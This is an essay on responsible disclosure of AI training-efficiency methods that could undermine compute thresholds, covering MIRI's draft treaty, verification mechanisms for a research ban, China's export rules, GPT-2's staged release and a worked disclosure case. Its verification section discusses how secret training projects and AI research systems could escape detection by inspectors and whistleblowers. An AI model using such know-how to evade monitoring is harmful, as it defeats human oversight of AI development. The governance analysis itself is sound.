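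A ban on efficiency papers might be even harder to defend in court than a ban on bomb designs. The government could argue in the bomb case that a hydrogen bomb has only one use, but a better training algorithm also helps hospitals and universities. The government would also have to persuade a judge that an ordinary-looking paper about optimisers contributes to a danger that many experts consider unlikely. Governments could avoid some of this difficulty by controlling public grants before they tried to control speech. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

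Vague boundaries would cause trouble for researchers who want to comply. Suppose officials decide that a method has to double training efficiency to count as a dramatic saving. Eight methods that each make training 10% more efficient would escape the restriction, but together they would more than double efficiency, since 1.1^8 is about 2.1. The broader version closes this loophole by restricting every improvement, but then it covers a large part of machine learning.

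The exception for applications is also unclear, because a training method developed for medical images could also work for language models. The international office could make the rules more accurate over time by changing its definitions as it learned more, but a student might then choose a legal thesis topic and find it banned two years later.

These restrictions would also do serious harm if they proved unnecessary. The draft acknowledges that its agreement would give up useful AI abilities, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. It also suggests that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Someone who shares the draft's view of the danger could reasonably accept such measures, but anyone who thinks the main risks come from misuse by criminals, or from the power of a few companies, would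 find it hard to justify punishing researchers for publishing a cheaper training method.

The authors also admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. Article VIII is therefore useful as a description of what it would take to keep a compute limit effective for a long time, not as a guide to what researchers may legally publish in 2026. Anyone who wants a compute limit but rejects restrictions on research needs another way to deal with better algorithms, such as repeatedly lowering the limit.

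### Could anyone enforce it?

In a 2026 paper, Scher considers how countries could check that nobody was doing banned research. He describes 28 possible mechanisms but notes that five are not verification in the usual sense.

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers |
| Monitoring organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, prepublication review |
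| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Inspecting training code for new methods |
| Preventing the spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Better security for algorithms that companies already have |

Scher thinks the best ways to find secret projects would be whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, both of which governments know how to use. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, he prefers automated checks that alert a human inspector only when they find something suspicious, because these would reveal fewer trade secrets.

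Scher roughly ranks 12 mechanisms for declared organisations by priority and puts prepublication review eighth. Researchers would submit their results to officials, and software might do the first check. This can stop a law-abiding author from spreading a method, but a company that quietly uses a banned method would never submit a paper about it. The low ranking makes sense if the aim is to stop the research altogether, but prepublication review would be more important to a government that mainly wants to slow the spread of efficiency methods.

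A more promising check would be for inspectors to review the code for every large training run on declared chips. Many methods have to be shown to work in large runs, so inspectors could catch a new algorithm when somebody tried to use it at scale. This would work best for the scale-dependent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important. It would work much less well for early experiments, because many useful ideas need so little computing power at first that no known technique could reliably detect the work.

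The number of people involved is large but perhaps manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Secrecy failed to stop the spread of the centrifuge, even though far fewer Americans had access to its secrets.

Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, an efficiency gain that now takes one year would take between 10 and 100 years. He calls the guess speculative. Progress might fall less than effort, because competing teams now duplicate much of each other's work.

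AI systems that can do research could make this estimate wrong. Anyone can copy such a system, and it has no colleagues who might report it, but officials can monitor it closely without violating a person's privacy. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can replace the human experts a secret project would otherwise need to recruit.

Governments could abuse some of the checks, using employee monitoring, searches and interviews to persecute critics or steal commercial secrets. Scher warns about political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. Whistleblower rewards carry less of this risk, which is another reason to try them first. Scher remains uncertain how well countries could verify a ban overall.

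### China's draft export rules

China's commerce ministry proposed a narrower kind of control on 16 October 2026, when it published draft export rules for 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites or apps. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

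The Chinese draft exempts methods that are already public from export licensing, much as the American exemption does for published information. DeepSeek's published techniques for coping with slow links between chips would therefore stay available to everyone. The exemption is almost the opposite of Article VIII of MIRI's draft, which would make publishing a banned method an offence.

An exemption for technology that is already public may not cover a researcher publishing a new method for the first time. American rules explicitly exempt manuscripts that their authors intend to publish. If Chinese officials took a stricter view, they could slow one of the main sources of open efficiency research without any agreement with the United States. The ministry has said that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that open-source exports will get simpler licensing, so a broad restriction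 on papers seems unlikely for now.

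## What can a researcher do besides publishing in full or staying silent?

A researcher can delay publishing an efficiency method, publish only part of it, or warn regulators before everyone else, though an employer's rules may limit these choices. OpenAI tried several such compromises with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and both the company and its critics wrote about what happened.

### GPT-2, released over nine months

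OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) calls this a staged release. OpenAI wanted to learn from each model before releasing a more capable one.

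The delay let OpenAI learn how credible people found the model's writing. When researchers at Cornell University asked them, the May version scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. The company had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August, it had estimated that a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but when it released the largest model in November, its own detector caught only about 95% of that model's output.

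By June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model the same size as the largest GPT-2. He estimates in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that it took about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800, plus a large amount of free computing from Google. He announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to, but he kept it private after talking to other researchers.

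In August, two master's students at Brown University released their own version, so the largest model stayed out of public hands for about six months. The students had never worked on language models before, and *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of the computing at about $50,000. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Leahy's restraint made no difference in the end, because only one team had to release a copy for the model to become public.

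Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which it wasn't. They also thought defenders needed large language models to recognise machine-written text. OpenAI partly agreed, since it cited better detection as a reason for releasing the largest version.

The publicity around GPT-2 may have created some of the danger. OpenAI monitored online forums and found people discussing how to misuse the model, but it attributed this interest to news coverage of the announcement, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

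People who worked on the GPT-2 release still disagree about it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI argued in 2025 that its fears had been overblown, and Miles Brundage, its former policy lead and a co-author of the 2019 report, accused it of rewriting its safety history. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Jack Clark, another co-author, compared the decision to financial trading, where somebody can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. The lack of visible misuse can't settle the argument, because the delay may have worked or the model may never have been very dangerous.

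GPT-2 is also an imperfect guide to efficiency research. OpenAI published the method in February and held back the finished models. The main contribution of an efficiency paper is its method, so a team that publishes a small-scale version has already given away the idea. The team could still delay its results from large models, including the settings that worked. That would protect less than withholding the whole paper, but it would let other researchers check the basic claim. Evidence on how well such compromises work is scarce. The forum post *staged release* says its author had seen only one analysis of the practice, and criticizes people for now using the term much more vaguely than they did for GPT-2.

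### Announcing a result without the method

In 2025 Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, found a way to cut the resources needed for a key step in quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography by a factor of ten. This was also efficiency research, though on code-breaking. He wanted to publish it as usual, but this time people objected that the details might help attackers more than defenders.

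When Google disclosed quantum vulnerabilities in cryptocurrency, it compromised by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers confirm that somebody has a solution without learning what it is. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explain that the company consulted the US government first and wanted to give defenders accurate estimates of the resources an attack would require without showing attackers how to carry one out. They urged other teams to do the same.

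The secret lasted two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, combined ideas from Google's earlier papers and published a design with similar resource requirements, slightly better on one measure. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) gives several reasons to expect the next secret to be short-lived too. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. A hostile government also learns from the announcement whom to threaten. Gidney now thinks "we should just publish openly."

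Two months is probably shorter than usual, because Google had already published the main clue. But efficiency teams often have earlier papers that reveal just as much. Jaghouar and colleagues reproduced DiLoCo from its paper alone. The GPT-2 replicators also had to guess some of OpenAI's training details. The Brown group tried several times to reach the authors without success, yet its model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the texts the group tested.

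Leaving out the method also makes mistakes harder to find. Another researcher found bugs in Google's proof software, since fixed, that would have let it accept designs that didn't work. A training team would have even more trouble proving its claim, because the evidence that a method preserves a model's quality comes from experiments. Outsiders would have to repeat the experiments or trust somebody who had watched them.

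A milder version of the same idea, which several experts suggested to Axios in *Computer science's public safety question*, is to leave out only the code. This protects against people who can run a program but can't write one. Few of them could train a large model anyway, so the benefit is small for low-communication training. Leaving out the code could matter more for compression, where a finished tool lets many people with ordinary computers use a method they could not have programmed.

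### Sharing with a few people

A team that delays publication can still get some outside scrutiny by sharing its work with selected researchers. OpenAI gave four research groups early access to the larger GPT-2 models. Cornell studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text.

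Sharing models privately took a lot of negotiation, though. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard agreement would suit every case, and suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models. They also warned that each additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely, and that private sharing can disadvantage researchers with little computing power. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 somebody leaked the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its developer began offering access through a hosted service.

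An efficiency method is harder to contain than a set of weights because a person can remember it, as Gernot Zippe did with the design of the Soviet centrifuge. Sharing a method with only a few groups makes most sense for a specific task with an end date, such as asking a safety laboratory to test whether it works on larger models. This approach doesn't suit a team that wants to help every small safety group, because the team would have to tell almost everyone.

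### Who could patch a compute threshold?

Computer security has a well-developed compromise called coordinated disclosure. Somebody who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Babbush and Neven point out that leading security groups, including Google's Project Zero, set strict deadlines, and that an international standard covers the practice. Without a deadline, a company might leave a flaw unfixed for years.

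No single body controls all the compute thresholds. The European Commission can update the European one, only legislators can change the number in California's law, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can amend the US rule on remote access to chips. A team whose method weakens all of them would have to warn each body separately. A publication deadline would also put less pressure on a legislature than on a company that fears losing customers. If the legislature missed it, the team would have to choose between waiting indefinitely and publishing while the public was still unprotected.

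Changing a rule can take days or years, depending on when one starts counting. The US rule that counts linked data centres together took effect four days after officials announced it, but three years after DiLoCo appeared. President Trump's order on virus research called for a new policy within 120 days, and the government took about 14 months. Even an agreed remedy can take years to put in place. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the newly discovered weaknesses in current encryption through classified channels, but has kept its existing timetable. That timetable requires the highest-priority systems to switch to new encryption by the end of 2030.

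Telling regulators early is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and helps even if another team already has the method. An efficiency team could write to regulators when it sends its paper to experts for comment, as MIT did with the NSA, and would need to explain only what the method makes possible.

The bigger risk is what the authority does next. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their discoveries about encryption promptly, and Anthropic says the two companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. According to reports cited in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026), both companies then paused their cryptography research, Anthropic as early as October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the government's response to a secret regulatory regime.

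Partial disclosure also alarmed people who could not judge the danger. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and officials issued statements to calm them. A low-communication method is much less likely to cause a panic or attract the NSA's attention. But a team that wants to keep control of its work should choose a publication date before it contacts anyone, and include that date in its message.

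### Publishing the remedy too

Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, proposed in the Axios article that researchers who publish potentially harmful work should also discuss technologies or policies that could reduce the harm. Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre, a security analyst, replied that in rare cases researchers should not publish such work at all. Scharre was thinking of findings that are hard to make but easy to reproduce.

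MIRI followed something close to Hecht's advice in April 2026. One of its researchers had found a gap in the international agreement MIRI had proposed the year before. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI disclosed the gap, proposed an amendment to close it, and invited readers to discuss the findings privately before the full study came out. Rahman published that study seven weeks later, with further countermeasures.

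Disclosing a weakness in its own proposed treaty was an unusual choice for MIRI, which has a history of secrecy. It made sense because no country had signed the treaty, so nobody could exploit the weakness. MIRI had also written the text and could correct it the same day. It argued that governments are more likely to adopt an agreement without loopholes. If MIRI had kept quiet, a country might have signed the flawed version.

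An efficiency team whose method weakens an existing law can draft an amendment but can't enact one, and developers can use the method while officials are still reading the proposal. The draft may still save officials months of work, because the team understands better than they do what the method changes. If the team can't think of any workable amendment, it has also learned that publication could do lasting damage.

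### Choosing another project

Choosing a different project at the start is the most secure option, because a method that nobody has developed can't leak. It also usually requires the smallest sacrifice from the researcher. A doctoral student who drops an idea in the first month loses far less than one who has to withhold a thesis. The disputes over virus research led American officials to the same conclusion, and they now review proposals more than manuscripts.

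But it is hard to predict what research will lead to, as Soares found when he tried to explain which of MIRI's ideas were safe to share. Someone else may also develop the method anyway, and a researcher who has left the field can't warn regulators about it. Leaving works best when a safer project uses the same skills. A specialist in low-communication training could, for example, study how inspectors might recognise such training, or work on compression methods that let independent researchers examine large models.

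### A worked case

Suppose a university team has finished work on a method that lets distant groups of chips train a model while exchanging a tenth of the data that the best public method requires. In a model with 1 billion weights, the method causes no loss of quality. Every number in this case is illustrative except the timings of two real training runs.

The team first estimates the time to **rediscovery**. It guesses that six other teams are working on the problem, that each would need four years on average, and that half would publish. The formula for delay then gives an average of 8 months until another team has the method and 16 months until one publishes it.

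The leading companies would benefit little. Kryś and colleagues note that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, so these companies already have ways to connect their sites. Even volunteer networks would gain only modest speed from exchanges that were ten times shorter. Exchanges took only about 6% of the time in the Covenant-72B run and 18% in INTELLECT-1, so the change would have sped up the runs by about 5% and 19%. The bigger change is that people with slower connections could take part. The method would therefore mainly help start-ups, academics, volunteer networks, and any developer whom governments want to restrain and who can't gather enough chips in one place.

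The governance tool at risk is a national register of computing clusters, because the method would make its definition of linked sites outdated. The method would hardly affect export controls. Officials can revise the definition in nine months once someone tells them about the problem.

If the team publishes at once, the register has a known gap for nine months. If it waits for the revision, the gap becomes public early only if another team publishes first. Let T be the number of months officials need and τ the average number of months until another team publishes. On average, waiting prevents

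τ × (1 − e^(−T/τ)) = 16 × (1 − e^(−9/16)) ≈ 6.9 months

of public exposure, which leaves about two. The method has a 57% chance of staying unpublished for the full nine months. The team should therefore warn the officials now, send them a draft definition, and publish once they have revised the rule or another team has published. The warning matters at least as much as the delay, because there is a 68% chance that another team will have the method within nine months, whether or not it publishes.

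The next table changes the two estimates that matter most.

| Average time until another team publishes | Time officials need | Public exposure that waiting prevents | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 9 months | 6.9 of 9 months | Warn officials, wait for the revision, then publish |
| 3 months | 9 months | 2.9 of 9 months | Warn officials and publish soon, with a proposed amendment |
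| 16 months | 5 years | 15.6 of 60 months | Warn officials, hold the method back and start another project |
| 3 months | 5 years | 3.0 of 60 months | Warn officials and publish soon |

If another team is likely to publish within three months, the method has only a 5% chance of staying unpublished until the revision. The researchers who withheld it would lose credit and outside scrutiny in return for probably less than three months of protection.

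If officials need five years, secrecy will almost certainly fail before they finish, but it still shortens the exposure by more than a year. Withholding this method is reasonable because the method does little for safety research. A team whose method would let hospitals train a shared model on private records might decide to publish anyway.

The table shows months of exposure, not how much harm is done in them. At present that harm is probably small, since the largest public run of this kind used about a twentieth of the computation that the European threshold allows. The team should therefore limit how long it will wait, perhaps to a year, in case the officials take two years instead of nine months. It should also keep checking its estimate of how soon others will rediscover the method. If a rival posts a method that cuts communication fivefold, the three-month estimate becomes more plausible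 than the 16-month one, and the team has much less reason to wait.
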